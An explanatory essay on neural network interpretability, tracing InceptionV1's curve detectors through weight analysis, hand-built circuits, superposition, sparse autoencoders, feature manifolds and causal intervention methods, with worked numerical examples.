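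This small example uses invented numbers to show how the arithmetic works. It has a full detector for arches, shaped like the top of a circle, and an early detector for the same orientation. The left grid holds the weights, and the other two hold the early detector's activations for two images. Each grid is 5 by 5, but the bottom two rows are omitted because they contain only zeros.

```
   weights            arch in image      straight line
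 0  2  2  2  0        0  2  3  2  0      1  1  1  1  1
 2 -1 -1 -1  2        1  0  0  0  1      0  0  0  0  0
-1  0  0  0 -1        0  0  0  0  0      0  0  0  0  0
```

To get the early detector's contribution, multiply each activation by the weight in the same place and add up the products. For the arch, this gives

2·2 + 2·3 + 2·2 + 2·1 + 2·1 = 18

With a bias of −6, the pre-activation is 12, and the full detector fires. The straight line activates the early detector weakly at five positions, because a line is a poor match for a small curve. Only three of those positions have positive weights, so the sum is 6, the pre-activation is 0, and the neuron does not fire. Moving the line down a row lowers the sum to 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 1.

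The negative weights from opposing detectors could also explain why 3b lacks the echoes seen in 3a, which are weaker responses to opposite curves. Suppose the bottom of a cup-shaped curve runs along the top row of the grid, and the early arch detector responds with an echo of 1, 2 and 1 at the three middle positions. This contributes 2·1 + 2·2 + 2·1 = 8. After the bias of −6, 2 would remain, so the full detector would echo too. But the same image also activates the early cup detector, say at 2, 3 and 2. If the weights from this detector along the arc are −2, it contributes −14. The total is then 8 − 14 − 6 = −12, which the ReLU turns into 0.

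In a full detector that prefers another orientation, the arcs of weights are rotated to match. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. The symmetry makes the circuit much easier to describe, because rotating the description of one of the ten neurons gives roughly the other nine. It also provides evidence, because an interpretation based on one neuron predicts the pattern of weights in its neighbours, which researchers can check.

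### How the neuron is built and how later layers use it

Olah and colleagues' first argument from the weights, which they call "feature implementation", is that the weights leading into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves. They saw nothing in the weights to suggest that anything other than curves makes the neurons fire, although they acknowledge that they don't understand what many of the smaller weights do.

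Different circuits can respond to images in the same way, so image tests can leave open which circuit a network uses. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits thread, describes neurons that compare fine and coarse texture. At least two constructions could make such a neuron prefer one orientation, and the researchers examined the weights to find out which one the network uses. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) selected neurons in another network by their responses to synthetic images, but suggests that a more definitive criterion would also require matching circuitry.

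The next argument, feature use, concerns the later neurons that take a curve detector as input, which Olah and colleagues call its clients. The clients of the 3b curve detectors include neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in three dimensions, and the researchers report that these neurons use the curve detectors as expected. In a circle detector, for example, the weights from the arch detector should be positive near the top of the grid, and those from the cup detector should be positive near the bottom. There would be no reason for that arrangement if the supposed curve detector were really detecting clocks.

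Feature use therefore supports the stronger reading of "this neuron represents curves", which is about how later layers use the activation. But the labels for the client neurons also come largely from images, so a wrong label could make a wrong reading of the curve detector look reasonable. A large weight also doesn't guarantee that the connection matters to the network's final answer.

Olah and colleagues propose testing an explanation of a circuit by editing its weights, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change. Olah reported one such edit in a different circuit. After the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

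### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The remaining argument, which is the most demanding, relies on the equivalent of a clean-room reimplementation. In software, this means writing a program from a description of another program, without copying its code. Olah did the equivalent for the curve detectors, and Nick Cammarata extended the work for *Curve Circuits*. Olah wrote a short Python program that set the weights of an empty network according to the team's account of the algorithm, without any training. The resulting network went from pixels to curve detectors in five layers, with hundreds of neurons and around 50,000 parameters.

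The researchers then showed both networks the same drawn curves and plotted the responses side by side. According to the summary of *Curve Circuits*, the hand-built detectors "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations, though it gives no figure for how closely. The hand-built detectors lack the originals' tolerance for different colours and textures.

The team's account covered how the network assembles a curve from lines and smaller curves, and this part worked when they built it. The shortfall arose because the account left out much of what lets InceptionV1 find curves in photographs, where colours and textures vary. The 50,000 parameters are therefore a good test of the account of shape, but they show little about how much of the natural circuit anyone understands.

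Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses this study as an example of mechanistic explanation, which philosophers have studied mainly in biology and neuroscience. In this kind of explanation, scientists break a system into parts and operations, work out which part performs which operation, and sometimes recompose their findings into a working model. The curve study did all three, including the optional recomposition.

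Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result, and engineers could design a curve detector from textbook knowledge without ever looking at InceptionV1. Similar responses therefore show only that the proposed algorithm is sufficient for the behaviour. Showing that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm also requires evidence from its implementation: it has the same kinds of intermediate neurons in the same order, with the same arcs of positive weights between them. The two arguments together are much stronger than either alone.

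### Images that nobody has tried

The formula for z makes Olah's comparison of weights to program code more concrete. No activation is below zero after a ReLU, so an input with a negative weight can only lower z, and an input with a weight of zero has no effect. If a neuron has a negative bias and its only positive weights come from early curve and line neurons, no image can activate it unless at least one of those early neurons is active.

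Tests with images cannot establish that a statement about a network's behaviour holds for every image, because the next image might be an exception. The proof by Geirhos and colleagues relied on the fact that many different functions share the same extremes, and knowing the weights rules out nearly all of those functions. Olah and colleagues write that, for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become "questions of mathematical reasoning".

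The guarantee, however, covers only how a neuron responds to activations in the layer below, and the claim that the neurons there detect early curves rests partly on images. If an early curve detector sometimes fires for a patch of fur, the neuron above it may too, and the researcher's label for that neuron would then be inaccurate even though the formula is correct. Researchers could avoid labels by substituting one layer's formula into the next until only pixels remain, but the resulting expression, though exact, would be far too large for anyone to understand. Reading the weights therefore supports a general conclusion only to the extent that the labels are accurate for images outside the tests.

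### The weights left over

A real neuron is also less tidy than the imagined one. Layer 3a has 256 neurons, so a curve detector with a 5 by 5 patch has 6,400 weights from that layer. Researchers usually look at the largest ones. *Visualizing Weights* says "We don't know" how much of the neuron's behavior the remaining small weights explain.

Many small weights can together have a large effect. Suppose that 6,000 of the 6,400 weights are tiny, half of them 0.01 and the other half −0.01 (these numbers are again invented). Their contributions would cancel if all the corresponding activations were 1, but an image that activated only the inputs with positive weights, each at 1, would add 3,000 × 0.01 = 30, more than the matching arch contributed in the earlier example. There may be no such image, because the activations in 3a all depend on the same pixels. But such an effect would be consistent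 with the wisps in the heatmap of 3b:379, where tiny changes to a curve had large effects.

Some of the leftover weights may be a kind of noise. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, a network can store three features in two neurons as arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the stored activations and that feature's arrow. The dot product of any two different arrows is cos 120° = −0.5, so each feature appears to inhibit the other two, even if the network has no use for such a connection. The paper calls these unwanted connections interference weights.

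In the researchers' simplest simulations, two networks trained from different random starting points agreed on the useful weights but not on the interference. Separating useful weights from interference in a single large network is harder. Their sizes overlap, so a researcher can't just discard everything below a threshold. A more principled method is to delete each weight and check whether the network's performance gets worse, but the number of weights to check grows with the square of the number of features. The researchers call their note very preliminary, but they suspect that interference may be the main obstacle to using weights to understand a whole model, as opposed to its behaviour on one example. Interference may also be one reason why tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool a network.

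### Ignored ReLUs and accumulated errors

Between 3a and 3b, InceptionV1 first reduces the 256 activations at each position to a smaller set of numbers, then computes the 3b neurons from those numbers. Researchers multiply the weights of the two steps together to connect labeled neurons directly, and *Visualizing Weights* calls the products expanded weights. The 6,400 weights of a curve detector are expanded weights, so they also leave out the intermediate ReLU.

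Expanded weights can hide a strong connection, as the paired Gabor filters show. The second-layer neuron computes |z|, so it responds strongly to edges of both kinds. Without the ReLU, it would compute z + (−z) = 0, so its expanded weights are zero, as if edges had no effect on it. *Visualizing Weights* reports a real case of this in 3b:345, a neuron that detects object boundaries. It responds when texture changes from coarse to fine or from fine to coarse. The two cases cancel in the expanded weights, so neurons two layers back that strongly influence it seem almost unconnected to it.

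Researchers can avoid the cancellation by looking at one image at a time, where it is clear which ReLUs are on, but they then lose the ability to speak about images in general. Another option is to build networks differently. *Bilinear Decomposition* notes that no simple formula describes how features interact in a ReLU layer without reference to particular inputs. A bilinear layer has no ReLU. It multiplies pairs of inputs instead, so that each output is a sum of the form

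y = Σ_i Σ_j B_ij · x_i · x_j

The table of numbers B describes every interaction exactly, for all inputs. This helps with new networks, but not with InceptionV1.

Finally, the argument by induction requires understanding every input that matters, at every layer. In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. That leaves gaps in the layers that feed the curve detectors. Even good labels are approximations, and their errors can compound. As a rough illustration, if the description of each layer captured 90% of what matters and the errors were independent, the descriptions of five layers together would capture about 59% (0.9⁵).

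The hand-built network is the best check on this problem. It starts from pixels and runs through all five layers, so a serious misunderstanding at any stage should disturb the final responses. Its success with drawn curves suggests that errors in the account of shape stayed fairly small, but we can't say the same about colour and texture.

### Curves built from lines in vision transformers

InceptionV1 might have been unusual, so to show that circuits recur across networks, Olah and colleagues wanted to find matching features over several layers, with the same structure of weights between them. All convolutional networks combine small neighbouring patches, which makes such matches more likely.

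Unlike InceptionV1, a vision transformer can exchange information between distant patches of the image from the first layer on. Each layer adds its results to a running total for every patch, called the residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced one curve feature, which responds to the upper half of a round shape, back through this stream. Colour-contrast features in the first layer fed a line detector in the second. Line detectors fed a curve detector in the third, and line and curve detectors together fed the final feature in the fourth. The researchers describe this sequence as mechanistically similar to the one in InceptionV1.

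They did not read it from the weights, however. Their features are directions in the residual stream, which a separately trained network had picked out, and they estimated the connections from gradients. The importance of a connection from feature u to feature d is

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′)

where m is the quantity to explain, here the activation of the final curve feature, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. In words, they ask how much the result would change if u went back to its usual value, counting only the effect that passes through d. Because the formula contains the activations for particular images, it resembles attribution more than a reading of weights, and it gives no guarantee about images outside the dataset.

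The researchers checked their method on circuits for whole image categories by removing features and measuring how far the activations of later features fell. Their circuits scored 54.5% on this measure, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen ones. This suggests that the connections they find do affect later features, though only moderately more than random ones.

The comparison with InceptionV1 is also incomplete because the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all the image patches to keep the circuits small. Their diagram can show that line detectors contribute to a curve detector, but not where the lines have to be. In InceptionV1, the most convincing evidence was that the weights were arranged along an arc, and nobody has yet shown the same arrangement in a vision transformer.

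## Is the single neuron the right thing to interpret?

The label "curve detector" fits neuron 3b:379 fairly well. Neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic, responding to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, so no such label fits it. According to Olah and colleagues, its visualizations show that it isn't detecting some subtle property that these images share.

A neuron can respond to several kinds of image without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right. Earlier layers detect the two orientations in separate pathways that inhibit each other, and either pathway can activate the later neuron. The single label "dog's head" covers both orientations, whereas an accurate label for 4e:55 has to be a list.

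Weights are hard to interpret when neurons have several unrelated meanings. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them links 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings. For example, neuron 4e:55 responds to the fronts of cars and to cats' whiskers. A large positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron might exist because the front of a car is good evidence of a car, but the same weight also lets whiskers excite that later neuron. A researcher who sees only the weight can't tell which pairs matter.

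### Cars stored in dog detectors

Olah and colleagues found a clue to how such neurons arise. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than building the even better car detector the researchers might have expected.

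The network had already separated cars from dogs before some of its neurons mixed them again, so the mixing doesn't result from difficulty in telling the two apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many dog neurons, which are mostly inactive when the picture shows a car.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Two neurons store three features:

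| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 2 |

If x₁ and x₂ are the two activations, the next layer can recover all three features:

dog = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
cat = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
car = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

Each formula gives 2 for its own kind of image and 0 for the others. But someone who studied only neuron 1 would find that it responds to both dogs and cars. The scheme fails when a dog and a cat appear together. Their activations add up to (2, 2), so the next layer detects a car and no animals. This mistake matters little if such pictures are rare.

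Larger layers can represent far more features. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using the almost perpendicular directions causes the interference described earlier.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

If networks store features this way, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum:

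x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here the d's are directions that the SAE learns, b is a constant, and each f is the amount of one direction in this particular input. There are usually several times more directions than neurons, but most of the f's should be zero for any one input. The SAE computes the f's from x with one layer of weights and a ReLU, and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

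The first term is the error in the rewritten activations. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets how heavily. In the example above, describing a car as 2 of neuron 1 plus 2 of neuron 2 adds 4 to the sum in the penalty. A single direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), gives the same result with an f of 2.83, so it adds only 2.83. The penalty therefore favors using a spare direction for cars, even though the SAE is trained without labels for them.

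Liv Gorton applied SAEs to the first five layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. For layer 3b she used the 5 by 5 branch, with eight times as many directions as neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations in the gaps between those neurons' preferred orientations. A search through individual neurons could not have found these features, since no single neuron represents them.

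SAEs also split some neurons that had been hard to label. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and Gorton's SAE divided it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both.

Gorton suspected that the feature for both was a mistake by the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a larger λ. As λ rose, this feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the other two rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also means the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presented her results as examples, not a systematic survey. She later found that many features in 3b extend over several branches, so an SAE trained on one branch will miss some of them.

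### One loop instead of ten detectors

Thomas Fel, Nick Cammarata (who had hand-labeled the images for 3b:379) and colleagues argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the neurons and the SAE features are all partial views of a single object. This differs from the reading that seemed natural in 2024, that the extra features completed the family.

If we rotate a drawn curve through 360 degrees, each small turn slightly changes the activations of the whole layer, and the full turn brings them back to where they started. The activations therefore trace a closed loop, and the position on the loop encodes the curve's orientation. This loop is a manifold, a curved line or surface in the space of activations.

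The simplest loop is a circle, m(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the orientation. A detector that prefers orientation φ and has a threshold t then responds with

max(0, cos(θ − φ) − t)

With t = 0.97, the detector fires within about 14 degrees on either side of φ. Ten of these detectors, spaced 36 degrees apart, leave gaps of about 8 degrees between their ranges. The loop itself has no gaps, and we can always add another detector by choosing a direction between two existing ones, so there is no natural limit to how many there can be.

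An SAE has trouble representing the loop as a single object, because its penalty applies to each direction separately and even a plain circle needs two coordinates. When the penalty is strict, the SAE can reach a lower loss by approximating each short stretch of the circle with its own direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into finer pieces, and the training loss kept falling until dozens of directions were in use.

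Fel and colleagues instead group the directions into blocks and penalize the number of blocks in use:

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

Within an active block, the coordinates can take any values without extra penalty. Their overall size measures how strongly the feature is present, and their position shows which version of it is present, such as a curve at 40 degrees. The researchers first tried this on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, where they knew the right answer. Blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape on average, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE.

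In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the loop in one piece. The researchers had given the block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, so they could examine how the network uses the extra room. They broke the loop into harmonics, waves that repeat a whole number of times in one full turn:

m(θ) = Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

Here a_ω and b_ω are fixed lists of numbers, one pair for each harmonic ω. The first three harmonics account for 89% of the variance:

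| Harmonic | Share of variance | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | 59% | 360 degrees |
| ω = 2 | 18% | 180 degrees |
| ω = 3 | 12% | 120 degrees |

The second harmonic repeats every 180 degrees because cos(2(θ + 180°)) = cos(2θ + 360°) = cos 2θ. A neuron that reads mostly this harmonic therefore responds almost identically to an arch and a cup. This would explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after half a turn, an observation Fel and colleagues credit to Olah's group. Such a neuron seems to have two meanings when studied alone, but as a reading of the loop it has only one, the orientation of a curve regardless of which way it bends.

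The same arithmetic might explain the echoes in earlier layers, although Fel and colleagues don't make this connection. A direction that mixes two harmonics, such as cos θ + 1.5 cos 2θ, gives a large petal at the preferred orientation, where the value is 2.5, and a faint one at the opposite orientation, where it is 0.5.

### Are the harmonics real?

Harmonics can describe any response that repeats after a full turn, including noise, so finding some power in the second and third proves little. Fel and colleagues fed the same block an artificial input containing only the first harmonic, plus random noise as strong as everything else in the real response. The second and third harmonics then each carried about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% in the real loop. Their shares were even larger in the real activations that entered the block, at 25.9% and 16.8%. So the higher harmonics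 come from the network and were already present before the block.

The check doesn't rule out that layer 3b contains ten separate detectors, each with a narrow bump of activation around its own orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, their ten activations would change gradually and return to their starting values, so they would also trace a closed loop. A single slow wave can't form a narrow bump, so this loop would have higher harmonics too, and narrower bumps would have more of them. "Ten detectors" and "one loop" can therefore describe exactly the same activations.

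Evidence about how the rest of the network uses the activations could favour one description. The claim about the curve loop in InceptionV1 rests on geometry. Fel and colleagues call their analysis up to and including the curves "purely statistical", and they ran interventions only on a different network, an image generator. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how a language model uses manifolds. They moved activations gradually from one value of a concept to another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly along the way.

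### What happens to the original claim

The experiments on 3b:379 and the hand-built circuit remain valid. The ten neurons are real parts of the computation, since the network applies its ReLU to each neuron separately and the arcs of weights lead into particular neurons. Fel and colleagues call the large number of SAE features an artifact of the method. This is convincing for SAE features, because a larger SAE produces more of them, but less convincing for neurons, which are part of the network itself.

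When researchers rotated photographs, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's grew, which strengthens the claim that the neurons form a family. A loop seen from ten fixed directions would produce the same pattern.

The count of features has to change, because ten neurons don't amount to ten features. The layer already encoded the orientations of the detectors Gorton found in the combined activity of several neurons, so those detectors weren't really missing. The first of Olah and colleagues' three claims, that features correspond to directions, also needs amending. A direction yields one number, which can measure how well a curve matches a given orientation, but no single direction can represent the orientation itself around the full circle.

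Gorton suspected that two separate curve features share neuron 3b:359 in superposition. But if the neuron's two preferred orientations are about 180 degrees apart, it could instead be responding to the second harmonic, and splitting it into two features would be a mistake.

### Would a random direction have done as well?

The circle also weakens one of the usual reasons for trusting an SAE feature, which is that it responds cleanly. In the formula above, every choice of φ produces a clean response around one orientation, so even a random direction in the plane of the circle would look like a good curve detector. A clean response shows that the layer encodes orientation, but not that the SAE found the right unit.

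In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs against random alternatives more generally. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity, neither of which researchers ever know for a real network.

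When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions for each input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, because with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations produce nearly the same activation.

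Korznikov and colleagues then turned to language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random. They used three tests besides reconstruction:

- Interpretability: one language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it.
- Probing: the single best feature has to predict a concept, such as whether a review is positive.
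- Editing: changing the features should make the model say that Paris is in Japan, but not that people in Paris speak Japanese.

| Test | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close matches come mostly from a baseline that is only partly random, so these numbers are less damaging than they look. In this baseline, training could move each direction as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts learned feature has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

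SAEs with random directions usually did worse than trained SAEs. In one comparison they explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for a trained SAE, and their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74. They matched trained SAEs only in probing, where both scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity. The SAEs had more than 70,000 directions, so a few will match almost any concept by luck. The results therefore weaken the probing test most. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

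Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to control for luck with a statistical test. The test compared each of 512 features from a very small language model with an artificial copy that had similar correlations with the other features but no link to the labels. Only 129 features passed as relevant to the sentiment of film reviews. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations, but that goes too far, because a feature unrelated to sentiment may represent something else.

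### Do manifolds explain the failures?

Bhalla and colleagues come closest to defending SAEs, although they address earlier negative results and not the random baselines. They trained five kinds of SAE on a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and examined how the SAEs represented manifolds for concepts such as days, years and colours. A small fixed group of directions could in principle span each manifold, but the SAEs used many more, with overlapping and partly redundant roles, a pattern the researchers call dilution.

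They argue that this explains two common complaints about SAEs. The first is that SAEs trained on the same activations often find different features. This would happen if the features were pieces of a loop, because there are many equally good ways to divide a loop. The second is that turning up a single feature often has little effect or spoils the output. On a curved manifold, turning up one feature would push the activations off the curve instead of along it.

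Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains the SAE failures on artificial data. The true features there were single directions, as SAEs assume, and three of the four kinds of SAE still missed more than 90% of them. Manifolds may add to SAEs' problems, but they aren't the only cause.

How much they add is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues worried that an SAE might use most of its directions on a few common manifolds and miss rarer features. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving n directions to a manifold reduces its error to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the error on common manifolds falls so slowly that adding directions there keeps reducing the total error more than using them on rarer features would. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features. But when the points on their artificial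 manifolds also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped adding directions to each manifold. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case resembles real networks.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that, in real models, enlarging an SAE improved its reconstructions more slowly in the layers where the activations curve most. Curvature may be the cause, because a flat piece laid against a curved surface misses it by an amount proportional to the curvature times the square of the distance from the point of contact. But the evidence is a correlation across layers, so other differences between the layers could be responsible.

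### Who chooses the units?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had given a more general diagnosis in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He argues that polysemanticity appears when researchers choose the units themselves. They pick something easy to measure, such as a neuron, a direction or a simple component of a weight matrix, and treat it as the natural unit for representing a concept. If the network's concepts divide up differently, each chosen unit will seem to mean several things. Wentworth's slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is the set of basic things into which someone divides a subject.

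He compares this to modeling a system with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. If the tree has to be enormous, people may conclude that the system is hopelessly complicated, when a tree was just the wrong kind of model.

Wentworth doesn't demand perfect units. An approximation is good enough for him if it holds everywhere. Suppose a measured score M is always within ε of the true value V. If x is the option with the highest measured score and y is the one with the highest true value, then

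V(x) ≥ M(x) − ε ≥ M(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε

so choosing by the measured score loses at most 2ε. The guarantee disappears if M is badly wrong even in some rare situation, because the search may lead straight to it. By this standard, a label that is slightly inaccurate for every image is safer than one that is perfect for photographs and useless for anything unusual.

The curve manifold supports Wentworth's diagnosis quite well. With neurons as the units, the network seemed to have ten curve detectors with unexplained gaps between them, and some other families oddly repeated after half a turn. Using SAE directions filled the gaps but increased the number of detectors. All of this follows from one loop with a few harmonics. Wentworth had also questioned the choice of directions as units, more than two years before *Structuring Sparsity*.

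But a block of directions is also a human choice, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that language and video will need other units, and they propose treating each kind of unit as a hypothesis and comparing it with rivals. In DINOv3, a more recent vision model, blocks of two to four directions described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. Comparing units this way is better than picking them by convenience, but it measures only how compactly researchers can describe the activations, and later layers may not rely on the most compact description. Wentworth wants a way to derive the units from the network's structure and its training environment, which he presents as an unsolved problem.

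The diagnosis also doesn't cover every kind of polysemanticity. For example, no loop connects cats' faces to the fronts of cars. A better choice of directions may separate the two, but superposition can leave some ambiguity in the network itself, which no choice of units removes. In the example with two neurons, a car produces the activations (2, 2), and so does a dog beside a cat.

There may not be one right set of units for a layer. A circle detector must respond to which way each piece of curve bends, so it needs the first harmonic. A stripe detector needs only the stripes' angle, so the second harmonic would be enough. If later neurons use the same loop in different ways, "ten detectors" could be a good description for some of them and "one loop" for others. Comparing those neurons' weights with the harmonics would be one way to find out.

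## Do causal tests single out one interpretation?

Weights show how later neurons could use a layer's activations. Researchers can also test this directly by changing an activation while the network runs and observing what happens to the output. Such a change is called an intervention.

Recordings alone can't show whether a network uses the information an activation carries. Suppose neurons a and b both have an activation of 1 for every photograph of a dog and 0 for every other photograph, and the network's output for "dog" is 3a + 0b. The recordings fit 0a + 3b just as well. Setting b to 0 for a dog photograph rules out the second formula, because the output stays at 3 instead of falling to 0.

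Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Ordinary inputs show how the output depends on activations only for the combinations of activations that occur in practice. If an intervention creates any other combination, no statistic computed from recordings on ordinary inputs can determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

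They give an example in which the language model Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the SAE feature that their statistical test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, but the overall results show the same pattern. When deleting a single feature had any effect, predictions based on the network's gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with only 17 to 35% for predictions based on correlations.

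### Removing activations and copying them

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a neuron's activation, usually by setting it to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for that neuron, so researchers sometimes use its average value or its value on another input instead.

The choice of replacement values can reverse the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the selected neurons their values from questions about other countries had almost no effect. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The later layers evidently relied on a nearly constant signal,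 much like a bias, which showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Yavuz tried it on riddles with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the answer, Scar. When he copied 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question of who the main character is into the riddle, the model answered "Simba". Across three models, such patching made the answer begin with the intermediate step in 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 riddles. Patching random neurons never did. Patching in activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

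Patching a direction instead of whole neurons can also make a network seem to use a property it ignores. Suppose a layer's activation is a pair (c, d), where c is 1 or −1 depending on the property, d is always 0, and the output equals d. The network ignores the property, but the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) still correlates with it because c does. If we patch this direction from an input with c = 1 into one with c = −1, the activation moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The output changes only because the patch moved d, which never varies on ordinary inputs.

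Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2024. Lin and Liu argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers who make causal claims should therefore state their assumptions, for example that a patch doesn't activate a pathway the network normally leaves unused. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions. They picked the papers by hand, so we can't infer from this how common the omission is.

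### A Boolean example

Patching becomes a sharper test when a hypothesis predicts the exact result of each swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If each object is a 0 or a 1, a natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

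B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The following network, simplified from theirs, gives the same answers:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

An output of y = 0 means the pairs are alike, so it corresponds to C = 1. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together carry B₁: they are both 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it doesn't.

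To test this, run the network on a base input, but give h₁ and h₂ the values they have for a second input, the source. Then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compare the outputs. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. With (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source, B₁ is 0, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0:

| Base input | Activations swapped | Algorithm after swapping B₁ | Network after the swap |
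|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | h₁ and h₂ | Not alike | y = 1, not alike |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | h₁ and h₂ | Alike | y = 0, alike |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | h₁ only | Alike | y = 1, not alike |

The last row tests a different hypothesis, that h₁ alone carries B₁, and that hypothesis fails. The swap leaves h₁ and h₂ both at 1, a combination no input can produce.

In general, let V be a variable in the algorithm A, and let h_V be the activations in the network N that supposedly carry it. For every base x and source x′, the two outputs should agree:

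A(x, with V set to V(x′)) = N(x, with h_V set to h_V(x′))

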